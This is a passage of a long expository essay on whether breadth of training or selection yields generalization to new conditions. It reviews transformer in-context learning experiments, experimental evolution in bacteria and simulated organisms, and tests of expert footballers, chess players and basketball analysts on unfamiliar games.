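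Training therefore needs both enough tasks and enough spread among them, but past a certain number of tasks, only more spread helps. In this experiment, a network trained on 2,048 judges from a wide cap generalized to judges on the far side of the sphere, while one trained on seven million judges from a 90-degree cap did not.

The switch came at the same angle in networks with two, three and ten layers, but the angle depended on the kind of task. It was about 135 degrees when the judges gave only a pass or a fail. When the scores were a nonlinear function of the ingredients, it was about 60 or 135 degrees, depending on how the researchers drew the tastes.

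### Doing better than the optimum

In Goddard and colleagues' experiment, training favors the Bayes-optimal predictor for the cap, which gives zero probability to tastes outside it. However many cakes this predictor sees, it has to attribute the scores to a judge inside the cap. If the real judge is outside, it can at best settle on the nearest tastes at the edge.

That can be a poor match. For a judge 175 degrees from the reference judge, the nearest tastes in a 120-degree cap are 55 degrees away. The average squared difference between the scores of two judges an angle α apart is 2 − 2 cos α, or 0.85 at 55 degrees. Predicting a score of zero for every cake would give an error of 1, so the predictor that is optimal in training does only slightly better. With a 45-degree cap, its error is 3.3.

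The trained networks beat this predictor on the far side of the sphere whenever the cap was 45 degrees or wider. Goddard and colleagues point out that this was possible only because the networks had not learned the predictor that training rewards most. Part of their success must therefore come from their inductive bias rather than from the breadth of the training tasks.

One plausible explanation is that training on a wide range of tasks removes the reward for specializing, and inductive bias then determines what the network learns instead. Ordinary least squares works for any judge, and with ten ingredients and no noise it is exact after ten cakes. A predictor confined to the cap can therefore do better only on shorter lists, where it can use information about which tastes are likely. Goddard and colleagues' specialized networks did beat least squares on short lists.

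This advantage shrinks as the cap widens. With ten ingredients, knowing that a judge belongs to a 45-degree cap provides about 7 bits of information, while a 120-degree cap provides only about 0.09 bits. When specializing helps so little, the two methods perform almost equally well in training, and the networks' built-in tendencies seem to favor the general one.

The effect of noise fits this account. Random errors make each example less informative, so prior information about the judge stays useful for longer, and the cap has to be wider before the networks switch. The results with three ingredients fit less well, because belonging to a 120-degree cap still provides about 0.4 bits, yet the switch comes at the same angle. Goddard and colleagues have no theory that predicts the angle.

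Raventós and colleagues give more direct evidence that inductive bias matters, because they also changed the network while keeping the tasks the same. Their smaller network switched to the general method between 2,048 and 4,096 judges. Training on 8,000 judges is therefore enough for the smaller network but not for the larger one, which has more capacity to memorize. Penalizing large weights during training also lowered the threshold but made the predictions less accurate. No measure of breadth based on the tasks alone could predict these differences.

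A network might also seem to generalize just because its memory of the training judges is blurred. Raventós and colleagues tested this by blurring the first ideal predictor's record of the judges by whatever amount worked best on new judges. The networks still did better than this blurred predictor.

### When the scoring rule is new

Judges outside the cap have unusual tastes, but their scores still follow a linear rule. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested networks on nonlinear rules in *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?* They trained the networks on up to about a million linear tasks, roughly 30 times Raventós and colleagues' threshold, and tested them on quadratic tasks and on functions computed by small neural networks. In a quadratic task, the score depends on the square of each departure from the recipe, so a judge might dislike too little sugar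 as much as too much. Training on more linear tasks did not improve performance on either kind of rule.

With enough examples, the failing networks' errors came close to those of a linear formula fitted to the same examples. The errors even peaked when the number of examples equaled the number of inputs, as is known to happen in linear regression. A linear formula is useless for a quadratic judge, because if more sugar and less sugar lower the score equally, the best linear formula gives sugar a weight of zero.

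The two results are compatible, although Wang and colleagues consider theirs a refutation of Raventós and colleagues. For a network trained only on linear rules, a new linear rule is another draw from the same family, while a quadratic rule has a structure that was absent from training. Goddard and colleagues' nonlinear experiments don't contradict Wang's result either, because their networks were trained on nonlinear tasks of the same form as the test tasks.

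Training on more kinds of function helped, within limits. Wang and colleagues trained one network on linear, quadratic and neural-network functions together and tested it on four other kinds, including cubic functions and square roots. It did about as well as the best of three networks that had each trained on a single kind. It seemed to apply whichever kind of function from its training best fit the examples.

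Another of their experiments shows that transfer depends closely on which features varied in training. The network had to sort inputs by a hidden linear rule and label them with arbitrary symbols, which changed from list to list. Only networks trained with a wide range of symbols could use symbols they had not seen in training, as long as those symbols appeared in the examples. But when the hidden rule was quadratic, the wide range of symbols gave no advantage. Similarly, when Goddard and colleagues restricted the cakes instead of the judges, the networks needed a wide range of cakes to cope with unfamiliar ones, even though they had trained on judges of every taste.

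### Which unseen tasks are within reach

*The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (Kwon, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a network can handle a task it wasn't trained on if the task lies within the *span* of the training tasks, which means that it is a sum of them. Suppose there are 20 ingredients. Half of the training judges care only about the first five, and the other half care only about the next five. If sugar is in the first group and salt in the second, a judge who cares about both has zero probability of appearing in training. She is still within the span, because her tastes are a sum of tastes that training judges had.

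Kwon and colleagues proved that a simplified transformer with a single layer of linear attention predicts this judge's scores as accurately as the noise allows. The result is exact only in the limit of very long training and test lists. It applies to judges whose tastes are new combinations of tastes seen in training.

Tastes for the last ten ingredients lie outside the span. No training judge cared about these ingredients, so the network has learned to ignore them. If a group of new judges' tastes tilt away from the span by an angle θ, the error is

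*q* sin²θ + noise

where *q* is the number of dimensions in the span, in this case 10. The network misses a quarter of the variation in the scores at 30 degrees, half at 45 degrees and all of it at 90 degrees. Longer lists don't help. The result at 90 degrees agrees with Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025), in *Transformers Don’t In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, who found that transformers trained on linear regression fail when the new tasks are at right angles to all the old ones. Least squares would solve those tasks.

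Success inside the span again depends on the network's design. A Bayes-optimal predictor's output for these training judges would be based on each judge caring about only one group of ingredients, so it would be wrong for a judge who cares about both. The simplified transformer can't represent this restriction. Its training depends only on how much tastes vary in each direction overall, so it reaches the same solution as if every judge had cared about all ten ingredients.

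Kwon and colleagues confirmed both results in a six-layer transformer with ordinary attention. They also tried nonlinear functions. A network trained on multiples of three different curves, one curve at a time, could handle sums of the three, while a network trained on only one of the curves did worse the more the other two contributed to the sum.

But being within the span of the training tastes is not enough for some networks. Even a 15-degree cap contains ten judges whose tastes can be added and subtracted in the right proportions to produce any others. Every judge on Goddard and colleagues' sphere is therefore within the span, yet networks trained on narrow caps failed on the far side. One difference is that Kwon and colleagues' training tastes are centered on zero, so opposite tastes are equally likely, whereas a 15-degree cap contains no opposites.

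New combinations can also be harder than the three curves suggest. In one test, Wang and colleagues gave their mixed network sums of linear and quadratic functions, after training it on each kind separately. It did no better on the sums than a network trained only on neural-network functions. The sums had 20 inputs and 40 unknown weights, while Kwon and colleagues' curves had one input and three unknown weights.

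## Do populations that evolved in varied conditions cope better with new ones?

Biologists can test the breadth reply more directly than economists. They can keep some populations in varied conditions and others in constant ones for hundreds of generations, then put both groups in a condition that is new to them. But doing better in the new condition can mean two different things.

Suppose a hospital switches to a new disinfectant. On one ward, most of the individual bacteria *cope* with it because something they already have protects them. On another, nearly all of them die, but a few mutants survive and their descendants replace the rest within a week, so the population *evolves* resistance.

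If individuals can cope with new conditions, a prediction that treats organisms as if they were optimizers can be right about a particular organism immediately. If the population has to evolve, the prediction is right only after selection has acted again. In Alchian's example, an industry adjusts to higher wages in this way although none of its firms does. The experiments on bacteria mostly tested how individuals cope, and the computer simulations mostly tested how populations evolve.

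### Changing temperatures and random stresses

*Fluctuating temperature leads to evolution of thermal generalism* (Ketola, Mikonranta and colleagues, 2013) compared strains of the bacterium *Serratia marcescens* kept at a constant 31°C with strains kept at temperatures that varied daily between 24 and 38°C, with the same average. The strains from varying temperatures later grew better than the others across a range of temperatures. They also grew better in the presence of viruses that infect bacteria and protozoans that eat bacteria, neither of which they had encountered before. Their advantage was less clear when they were exposed to harmful chemicals.

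Faster growth could explain the result with predators, since a strain that grows faster will often outgrow its rivals when predators are around, even if it has no particular defense against them. This weakens what otherwise looks like strong support for the breadth reply, because viruses and predators are new kinds of conditions for a strain whose history varied only in temperature. The strains from the varying temperatures also did less harm to fruit flies they infected, which Ketola and colleagues take as a sign that broad tolerance can lower fitness in other settings.

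Karve and colleagues (2015), in *Escherichia coli populations in unpredictably fluctuating environments evolve to face novel stresses*, randomly changed the acidity, salt and hydrogen peroxide levels of the bacteria's broth every day for a month, or about 170 generations. At the end, the bacteria were no fitter under any of these three stresses. But they were fitter in four environments they had never encountered, involving antibiotics and heavy metals, according to IISER Pune, the Indian research institute where the group worked.

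This pattern is odd if the breadth reply is right, because populations should then succeed first in the environments that selected them, and succeed elsewhere as a result. The researchers had expected the same. The experiment may have been too short for the bacteria to improve under the original stresses. In a follow-up with combinations of the same stresses, *Escherichia coli populations adapt to complex, unpredictable fluctuations* (2016), the populations did adapt over about 900 generations, by reducing the trade-offs between environments.

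The researchers had also expected to find hypermutators, strains with unusually high mutation rates, but none evolved. Instead, the bacteria became better at pumping unwanted substances out of their cells.

### One, three or five antibiotics

In *Environmental complexity is more important than mutation in driving the evolution of latent novel traits in E. coli*, Karve and Wagner (2022) tested how the number of stresses a population evolved under affects how well it copes with new ones. They used five antibiotics that attack different parts of the cell. Some bacteria evolved with only one of the five, others with one of two mixtures of three, and others with all five together. Each of these eight treatments had eight populations. The researchers raised the doses until every population could grow at doses that would have cut the original strain's growth by 90 percent. They ran the experiment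 with both an ordinary strain and a "mutator" strain whose mutation rate was 22 times as high.

Karve and Wagner tested the evolved bacteria in 236 environments, each containing a different substance that inhibits bacteria. Neither original strain could grow in 52 of these, so any growth there was a new ability. They chose two typical clones from each treatment and counted an ability only if both had it. One such new ability appeared in mutator bacteria that had evolved with ampicillin. They could also grow with spectinomycin, a drug that blocks protein synthesis and that they had not been exposed to before.

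Bacteria that had evolved with more antibiotics had more new abilities, with a correlation of 0.87 for the ordinary strain and 0.82 for the mutator. A greater supply of mutations did not have this effect. After evolving with single antibiotics, the mutators carried 3 to 12 times as many mutations as the ordinary bacteria but did not have more new abilities.

The populations in the mixtures had also evolved for longer, about 600 generations compared with 100 to 200 for those in single antibiotics, and the extra time could explain the result. When Karve and Wagner adjusted for the number of generations, the correlation rose to 0.95 for both strains. But there were only eight treatments, and every mixture ran longer than any single-antibiotic treatment, so a statistical adjustment can't fully separate time from complexity. The three-antibiotic and five-antibiotic mixtures ran for the same time,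 and the comparison between them is consistent with the correlation, but there was only one mixture of five.

Another check compared ordinary bacteria from the mixtures with mutators from the single antibiotics. The mutators' higher mutation rate roughly made up for their shorter evolution, so both groups had been through a similar number of mutations. Each of the three mixtures still produced more new abilities than any of the five single antibiotics. So the number of mutations can't explain the difference, although the bacteria in the mixtures had been under selection for more generations.

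The bacteria in the mixtures also needed help to survive. On the seventh day, seven of the eight ordinary populations in the five-antibiotic mixture died out. The researchers restarted such populations from the previous day's samples, which would not happen outside a laboratory. They later raised the dose of only one antibiotic at a time.

### What a better pump can do

The bacteria in the mixtures met all their antibiotics at once, every day, so their conditions did not alternate as Ketola's temperatures did. Exposure to several drugs at once helps to explain which mutations spread. A bacterium that faces one antibiotic can survive by altering the part of the cell that the drug attacks. When five are present, a mutation that protects against several of them helps more than one that protects against a single drug.

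Many of these mutations affected a pump called AcrAB-TolC, which expels many kinds of antibiotics as well as bile salts, fatty acids and heavy metals. All six ordinary clones from the mixtures had at least one mutation in the genes that encode or regulate this pump, while none of the ten mutator clones from the single antibiotics did. Better pumps also protect bacteria against substances they have never encountered. Sutirth Dey, one of the researchers on the 2015 experiment, told The Hindu that resistance to multiple drugs "is only to be expected" once other stresses have improved the pumps.

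In one respect, this is what the breadth reply predicts. Selection with many demands favored a general solution over narrow ones, and the general solution worked in new situations. But a pump only protects a cell from substances it can expel. These can include substances the cell has never encountered, and the cell doesn't have to work out a response to them, but the pump can't help it with a different kind of problem, such as finding food.

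Assuming that the bacteria maximize their growth gives the right forecast for many new toxins, because in those cases the pump does what an optimizer would do. The assumption also implies that the bacteria save energy by pumping less when there is nothing to expel. Whether they do depends on how the pumps improved. According to The Hindu's report, the pumps in the 2015 experiment might have become more efficient, or they might have been working continuously. Continuous pumping would be closer to a fixed rule, like the baker's markup, than to a calculated response like his rival's.

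Every test environment in Karve and Wagner's experiment contained a harmful substance, so the tests could not reveal this difference. Karve and Wagner expect that other kinds of complexity might produce fewer new abilities. For instance, several food sources might not favor such widely useful mutations as strongly as several antibiotics do.

### When variation does not produce generalists

A population has to survive varied conditions before it can adapt to them. In *A sink host allows a specialist herbivore to persist in a seasonal source*, Laska, Magalhães and colleagues (2021) studied the wheat curl mite, a crop pest that thrives on wheat but can't sustain itself on smooth brome, a wild grass. They moved 30 populations between the two plants every three generations. All 30 died out within 22 generations. Ten populations that stayed on wheat all survived, reaching about 100 generations.

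Periods on wheat prolonged the mites' survival. Half of the populations that lived only on brome had died out after 4.5 generations, compared with 7.5 for those that alternated between brome and wheat. But the mites showed no sign of adapting to brome. In the field, they seem to use it as a refuge when there is no wheat, and they remain wheat specialists. A species can therefore live in a varied environment for a long time without adapting to more than one part of it.

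Results also depend on how conditions vary. In *Temporal variation favors the evolution of generalists* (2013), fruit flies evolved into generalists when temperatures changed over time, but not when they differed from place to place. The generalists were more fertile at all temperatures than flies with other histories. The review *Evolution of thermal performance curves* (2022) describes a similar success in *Paramecium*, a single-celled pond organism, but also an experiment in which *E. coli* under fluctuating temperatures adapted more to the high ones than to the low ones.

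Broad tolerance often reduces peak performance. Fasanello, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Fluctuating selection facilitates the discovery of broadly effective but difficult to reach adaptive outcomes*, exposed yeast to salt or copper at levels that stayed constant or alternated daily. Most populations exposed to alternating levels gained breadth but lost some performance, though a few were fitter than specialists in the specialists' own environment. The tests used the same stresses as the selection, so they don't show how the yeast would cope with a new stress.

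Plasticity can even be dangerous outside the range of conditions in which it evolved. Kozielska (2026), in *The effect of environmental change on plastic sex-ratio strategies*, simulated birds that adjust the sex ratio of their young to their surroundings, as biologists once reported in the Seychelles warbler. Suppose mothers in rich territories have mostly daughters and mothers in poor ones mostly sons. If every territory becomes rich, nearly all the young will be female, and there may soon be too few males. In the simulations, the birds' strategies usually shifted to suit the new conditions, but sometimes an improved environment made the sex ratio so extreme that the population died out.

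Adapting to fluctuations may also make a population slower to evolve. Ketola and Kronholm (2023), in *Experimental evolution of evolutionary potential in fluctuating environments*, found that strains from fluctuating environments had more non-genetic variation. Genetic differences then have less influence on which individuals survive, so selection is less effective.

### Circuits with interchangeable parts

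Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2008), in *Facilitated Variation*, simulated populations that have to evolve again and again. Their organisms were logic circuits with four inputs and one output, wired according to a string of inherited code. Such a circuit could connect four switches to a lamp. One goal might be for the lamp to light if switches 1 and 2 are set differently or switches 3 and 4 are set differently. Another might be for it to light if 1 and 2 are set *alike* or 3 and 4 are set differently. Both goals have the same structure, with one test for each pair of switches and a rule for combining the results.

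Some populations evolved toward a single goal, while others had a goal that changed every 20 generations to another with the same structure. After a few thousand generations, the populations with changing goals could often meet a familiar goal within one generation of its return, with only one or two mutations. Populations that had evolved toward a single goal took about a dozen times as many generations to adapt when it changed.

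The difference comes from how the circuits were structured. Those that evolved under changing goals had a separate section for each test, and a mutation at certain points in the code could switch a section from testing for "different" to testing for "alike" without affecting the others. Circuits that evolved under a fixed goal had no such sections, so a change in one place tended to disrupt the rest.

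Parter and colleagues then set goals that were new to every population. They mixed equal numbers of circuits from both histories and recorded whose descendants took over. When the new goal combined familiar tests in a new way, circuits with a history of changing goals won about 75 percent of the time. When one test was unfamiliar, such as "switches 1 and 2 are both on", they won about 70 percent of the time. But when the goal was random but similarly difficult, each group won about half the time. Populations with a varied history adapted to these goals no faster than the others, and sometimes more slowly.

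The simulations also evolved RNA, a molecule that folds into shapes, toward a target shape. RNA that had evolved in varied conditions had an advantage when the new target combined familiar parts in a new way, but not when one part was unfamiliar.

The circuits had an advantage on only a small range of goals. A goal specifies whether the lamp should be on or off for each of the 16 possible switch settings, so there are 2¹⁶, or 65,536, possible goals. Only 520 of them, less than 1 percent, consist of one test for each pair and a rule for combining the results. Parter and colleagues argue that natural environments tend to change within such a family. An animal always has to digest food, avoid predators and reproduce, though the details and combinations vary. This is plausible for many changes, but it is an assumption, not a result of the simulation.

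Changing the goals helped much less when they had no parts in common. Populations that alternated between two random goals usually evolved no circuit that could adapt quickly to both. Sometimes two unrelated goals happened to have solutions a few mutations apart, and populations then evolved the ability to switch between them, but they generally adapted poorly to new goals.

The advantage can also disappear quickly. Circuits that adapted easily usually had more gates than they needed for the current goal. When the goal stopped changing and selection even slightly favored smaller circuits, the populations lost much of their adaptability within a few tens of generations. A varied history is therefore weak evidence of adaptability in a population that has since spent a long time in constant conditions.

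### Learning the past too well

*How evolution learns to generalise* (Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues, 2017) explains such results using overfitting, a concept from machine learning. A system overfits when it matches the details of its past examples so closely that it does worse on new ones.

The researchers simulated networks of genes that produce insect-like bodies. Each body has four features, such as a tail or a pair of front wings, and each feature has two versions. Eight of these bodies formed a family, and selection rewarded three of the eight in turn. They then checked which bodies the evolved networks tended to produce from random starting points.

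| Selection | Bodies the networks tended to produce |
|---|---|
| Target changes every 2 generations | One compromise, unlike any of the three targets |
| Target changes every 40,000 generations | All three targets and, less often, three others from the family |
| Target changes every 4 million generations | Only the first target |
| Target changes every 20,000 generations, with a penalty for each connection | All eight bodies in the family |

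No rate of change was enough by itself to produce the whole family. At moderate rates, the networks first got better at producing both the three targets and the rest of the family. Later they kept improving on the targets but got worse at the rest. Some networks in the last section similarly found a general method and then lost it.

Three examples are too few to show which features go together. If the only target with a tail also has front wings, a network may link the two. The penalty for connections discouraged unnecessary links between features, which left the networks free to combine them in new ways. A penalty that was too heavy stopped the networks from learning anything. Random noise in the targets and a penalty for strong connections also helped, but less.

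The preference for few connections is an inductive bias, and it worked because the features in this family vary independently. If tails required front wings, the same preference could lead a network to produce bodies that don't work.

In *The efficiency of information gain by natural selection*, McGee, Kosterlitz and colleagues (2026) give the comparison with learning a firmer mathematical basis. They use regret to measure the fitness a population loses while adapting, and prove that in the long run selection is an optimal algorithm for the basic problem evolving populations face. But selection gathers information about the conditions a population has been through, and a population can learn about those conditions efficiently and still overfit to them.

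Inefficient selection can even help individuals cope with new conditions. In *How adaptive plasticity evolves when selected against*, Rago, Kouvaris and colleagues (2019) simulated ten environments, each with its own cue and best trait. A linear rule from cue to trait gives the best trait in all ten. But each individual lived in only one environment, and plasticity carried a fitness penalty, so a rigid individual with the best trait for its environment always did better than a plastic one.

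The populations evolved the right plastic response even when the environment changed every generation. They never had time to perfect a rigid trait, and a partly plastic response that helped in one environment was a good starting point in the next. When the environment changed only about every 4,000 generations, plasticity increased after each change but disappeared once the population had fully adapted. Lower mutation rates also favored plasticity, because they slowed adaptation to each environment.

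Something similar may happen in bacteria. IISER Pune reports a 2019 experiment by Chavhan, Karve and Dey in which larger populations of *E. coli* adapted faster than smaller ones but had weaker pumps and did worse under new stresses. Selection is usually more effective in larger populations, so it may have fitted them more closely to the environment they evolved in. This counts against the view that more thorough selection makes it more reliable, in every environment, to predict an organism's behavior by treating it as an optimizer.

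### 127 new tasks

In Parter's simulation, a varied history helped populations evolve toward new goals only when those goals were related to the old ones. *Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change* (Kumawat, Lalejini and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a varied history also helps with entirely new tasks. The study used Avida, a virtual world in which computer programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for space. Programs that carry out certain logical tasks get more processing time and so multiply faster.

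Two environments, A and B, each penalized the tasks that the other rewarded. Some populations stayed in A or in B for about 30,000 generations. Others alternated between them every 3, 30 or 300 generations on average. In the most varied history, the environment changed at random about every 30 generations among 64 possible states, each rewarding a different combination of the same six tasks.

The researchers first held the mutation rate constant. Alternating between two environments every 30 generations made it much easier for populations to return to a familiar one. Of the more than three million possible mutants one or two mutations away from a typical program in these populations, about 46,000 were perfectly suited to the other environment. The count was one for a typical program that had evolved only in A, and 16 for a typical program from the 64-state history.

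Kumawat and colleagues then moved the programs to an environment that rewarded 127 new tasks and let them evolve for another 30,000 generations. None of the histories gave a significant advantage, not even the one with 64 states. The large stock of useful mutants helped populations readapt to environments they had already experienced, but it didn't help them adapt to a new one.

The results changed when mutation rates could also evolve. In populations that started at 0.001 mutations per copied instruction, the typical rate fell to about 0.000007 in constant A but stayed near 0.0009 when the environment alternated every 30 generations. In the new environment, descendants of programs from the 30-generation alternation typically learned 42 tasks, compared with 30 for descendants of the original ancestor and 18 for descendants of programs from the 3-generation alternation. Programs from the 64-state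 history also did better than the ancestor.

To check that the mutation rate was responsible, the researchers gave the evolved rates to programs from the earlier runs, in which the rate had been constant. The differences between histories also appeared in these programs. When the researchers gave the ancestor's rate to programs that had evolved their own, the differences disappeared.

A higher mutation rate gives a population more attempts at a new problem, but it doesn't make each attempt more likely to succeed. Most mutations are useless or harmful, so we can't predict that a particular program will manage a new task. Karve and Wagner's finding that mutator bacteria had no more new abilities than ordinary bacteria is consistent with this. But their test measured whether the bacteria could grow within 48 hours, while Kumawat's programs had 30,000 generations to evolve.

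The pace of change also mattered more than the number of environments. The same two environments kept mutation rates high when they alternated every 30 generations, but not when they alternated every 3. The programs couldn't have evolved to adapt within their lifetimes, because they couldn't sense their environment. The penalties also prevented a generalist from succeeding in both environments.

### The same variation, different results

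Petak, Frati and colleagues (2025), in *The variability of evolvability*, gave simulated organisms a cue about their environment, so plasticity could evolve. Each organism was a row of cells that a gene network updated step by step, and the successive rows formed a pattern. The target pattern came from a simple rule that sets each cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbors. Two environments had the same rule but different starting rows, and each organism began its development from its current environment's starting row, which served as the cue. A network that captured the rule could therefore produce both targets, as well as the right pattern for a new starting row.

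The researchers created 105 such pairs of environments and compared populations that alternated between the two with populations that stayed in one. Alternation generally raised average fitness and made organisms less sensitive to mutations, but it had no consistent effect on the fitness of the best organisms. In some pairs, it helped populations escape from mediocre solutions. In others, populations that had evolved toward one target found the second harder to reach than if they had started at random. Bursts of random mutation improved fitness more reliably than changes in the environment did.

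Petak and colleagues examined 15 of the pairs more closely. In two, individuals evolved to use the starting row as a cue and could produce both targets, and some produced the right pattern from new starting rows. In another two, individuals suited only one target at a time, but the populations became faster at switching between targets by mutation. In many of the remaining pairs, the populations became no better at adapting by any of the researchers' measures. All 15 pairs used the same two starting rows and differed only in the rule, so nobody could have predicted which populations would cope with a new starting row from the number of starting rows or the distance between them.

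## Do people shaped by competition act rationally in unfamiliar settings?

Friedman's billiard player keeps his standing only by making good shots, so we can fairly safely predict his shots by assuming that he knows the geometry of the table. It is less clear how well he would solve a geometry problem on paper. Since the early 2000s, economists have run roughly this kind of experiment, recruiting people who have lasted in a competitive trade and giving them a task that requires the same reasoning in an unfamiliar form.

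Competition selects among these people, because footballers who play badly lose their places and dealers who trade badly run out of money. But people also learn during their careers. Veterans may be good at something because weaker performers left or because those who stayed improved, and most of the experiments can't separate the two explanations.

### Penalty kicks and playing cards

A penalty kick tests a player's ability to be unpredictable. The kicker chooses a side, and the goalkeeper has to commit to one at almost the same moment. Suppose a kicker who is stronger on his right has these chances of scoring, with left and right both as he sees them:

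| | Goalkeeper dives left | Goalkeeper dives right |
|---|---|---|
| Kicker aims left | 50% | 90% |
| Kicker aims right | 90% | 70% |

If the kicker always aims right, the goalkeeper will always dive right, and the kicker will score 70 percent of the time. Choosing sides by coin toss is no better, because the goalkeeper can then dive left every time and hold him to the average of 50 and 90, which is also 70. His best plan is to aim left one time in three, which lets him score about 77 percent of the time whichever way the goalkeeper dives. Game theorists call this *minimax* play, because it limits the damage that even a well-informed opponent can do.

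If a player acts rationally in a contest like a penalty kick, both of the player's options should succeed equally often, and no choice should depend on earlier ones, since an opponent could exploit any pattern. *A Sharp Test of the Portability of Expertise* (Green, Rao and Rothschild, 2016) cites two studies of real penalties in which professional footballers appeared to play this way.

In *Experientia Docet*, Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2008) had professional footballers and college students play a laboratory card game formally identical to a penalty kick. The professionals came very close to minimax on both measures, while the students were far from it. The researchers then had both groups play a game designed by Barry O'Neill that was new to all of them. Each player has a joker and three number cards, and both show a card at the same time. One player wins if both show jokers or if they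 show different numbers, and the other wins otherwise. Minimax play is to show the joker 40 percent of the time and each number 20 percent. The professionals again played much closer to minimax than the students did.

This finding has not held up well. Taken at face value, it would be strong evidence for the breadth reply, because the footballers transferred a skill from the pitch to card games and from two options to four.

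Wooders (2010), in *Does Experience Teach?*, reanalyzed the same data and found that professionals who had overused a card in the first half of the experiment tended to underuse it in the second. For example, a player who should show a card 33 percent of the time might show it 40 percent of the time early on and 27 percent later. His overall frequency would look right, but an opponent who noticed the pattern could have profited in both halves. A player who watches his totals and corrects them produces this correlation, which random play would not. The spread of frequencies across the professionals was also far from what minimax play would generate. The students were closer to minimax than the professionals in all these respects.

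In *What Happens in the Field Stays in the Field* (2010), Steven Levitt, John List and David Reiley then ran similar games with American professional footballers, world-class poker players, bridge professionals and students. None of these groups generally played close to minimax. FORRT's *Experientia Docet*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records this as a failed replication of the footballer study. The poker players' failure is especially informative because, as Green and colleagues point out, they get far more practice at randomizing than footballers, who see few matches decided by penalties.

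The footballers may not have had much of this skill to transfer. Penalty-kick datasets are too small to reveal moderate errors. *Professionals Do Not Play Minimax* (Kovash and Levitt, 2009) uses larger datasets from baseball and American football, and finds that pitchers throw too many fastballs and football teams pass too rarely. Both also switch between options more often than they would if they chose at random. Correcting these errors could win a baseball team as many as two extra games a year.

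Competition can leave such errors in place because they do little harm until an opponent responds. A kicker who faces a minimax goalkeeper scores 77 percent of the time wherever he aims, so always aiming right doesn't lower his scoring rate until the goalkeeper notices. In *The Beautiful Dataset*, Palacios-Huerta (2025) still defends using sport to test economic theory, and argues that it has provided the first successful test of various models, or the best one so far.

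### Grandmasters and trust

Chess players ought to be good at *backward induction*, which means working out the last move first and then each earlier move in the light of the later ones. Economists often study it with the centipede game, in which two players take turns either to stop the game or to pass. Levitt, List and Sadoff (2009), in *Checkmate*, used these payoffs:

| Where the game stops | Who decides | White gets | Black gets |
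|---|---|---|---|
| Turn 1 | White | $4 | $1 |
| Turn 2 | Black | $2 | $8 |
| Turn 3 | White | $16 | $4 |
| Turn 4 | Black | $8 | $32 |
| Turn 5 | White | $64 | $16 |
| Turn 6 | Black | $32 | $128 |
| Nobody stops | | $256 | $64 |

At turn 6, Black earns more by stopping. White can foresee this and should stop at turn 5, so Black should stop at turn 4, and so on back to turn 1, where White should take the $4. In experiments, very few people stop at turn 1.

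Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2009) reported an exception in *Field centipedes*. In their field experiment, 69 percent of chess players stopped immediately, including all 26 grandmasters, the holders of the highest title in chess. Levitt and colleagues followed this design closely with 206 players at two American tournaments, but only 3.9 percent of games ended at turn 1, and none of the 16 grandmasters who moved first stopped there.

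Passing was reasonable. The players who passed earned $44.85 on average. Even a cautious White player who plans to pass once and then stop will get $16 if Black passes and $2 if Black stops. Passing is therefore better than taking $4 unless more than six in seven Black players stop at turn 2, and only about one game in ten ended there.

In a laboratory experiment, Palacios-Huerta and Volij found that students came closer to the theoretical solution when they played against chess players, and that chess players stopped immediately less often against students. Facing a chess player doesn't improve a student's reasoning, so expectations probably explain much of the difference. A forecaster who assumes that chess players maximize their earnings therefore still needs to know what they expect of each other to predict their moves.

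Chess players may have carried over a habit of cooperation from tournaments, as well as backward induction. According to Levitt and colleagues, they often agree before a game to a draw, or agree to split the prize money 60–40. One grandmaster, whose experimental game went all the way to the end, explained his choices: "this man is my friend. I can trust him."

To remove the role of trust, the same players also competed in a race to 100. They took turns adding a number from 1 to 9 to a running total, and whoever reached exactly 100 won $10. Whatever number one player adds, the other can add the number that makes the two sum to 10, so a player who reaches 10 can go on to reach 20, 30 and eventually 100. In another version, players could add any number from 1 to 10. A player can then make each pair of moves sum to 11, so the totals to aim for are 1, 12, 23 and so on up to 89.

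Both versions require the same reasoning, but the players did far better in the 1-to-9 version, where the winning sequence consists of round numbers. In 57 percent of those games, someone had found the sequence by 10. In the 1-to-10 version, only 13 percent of games began with a 1 and continued correctly, while a player picking at random would start with 1 a tenth of the time. In nearly two-thirds of the 1-to-10 games, nobody found the sequence until 78 or later.

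Pairs who had already played the easier version found the winning sequence by 12 in almost 30 percent of their 1-to-10 games, about twice as often as pairs who had not. Fifteen players made no mistakes in either race. Ten of them had the chance to stop the centipede game at turn 1, and all ten passed, so an inability to reason backward can't explain their choice.

### Basketball games and jars of marbles

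The card games don't look much like football, and adding numbers doesn't look much like chess, so when experts fail at these tasks, the researchers may have misjudged what the experts are good at. To avoid this, Green and colleagues gave experts the same mathematical problem twice, once in its familiar form and once in a new one.

The 165 experts were basketball writers, analysts and executives on a panel run by ESPN, an American sports network. Before a playoff series, which is won by the first team to win four games, the experts estimated a team's chance of winning each of the seven possible games. From 2014 they also estimated its chance of winning the series. That chance can also be calculated from the game estimates. For example, a team with a 65 percent chance in each of its four home games and a 45 percent chance in each of its three away games has a 64.1 percent chance of winning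 the series. The experts' series forecasts differed from the calculated chances by an average of 6.7 percentage points, compared with 13 points for readers of an ESPN basketball blog.

The same ESPN editor then described seven jars, each holding 100 black and red marbles, and asked the experts for the chance of drawing at least four black marbles if someone took one from each jar. Each expert got five sets of jars. In four of them, the proportions matched the expert's own earlier game-by-game forecasts. The editor said that the exercise was meant to improve the playoff forecasts. Yet the average error on these sets was 14 points, twice the error for basketball and about the same as the blog readers' error. Experts who had been accurate about basketball were only slightly more likely to be accurate about marbles.

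In the fifth set, every jar held 95 black marbles. Most experts put the chance of at least four black draws at 95 percent, but the actual chance is more than 99.98 percent. They seem to have had reliable intuitions about playoff series but no method for combining probabilities.

However, the experts learned quickly. Their average error fell from 16 points on the first two matched sets to 11 on the next two. The researchers also tested novices online, with payments set so that their early accuracy matched the experts', and the novices improved more slowly. Expertise therefore made the new task easier to learn, even though it didn't help at the start. A forecaster who assumed these experts would optimize would have been badly wrong about their first answers and less wrong about later ones.

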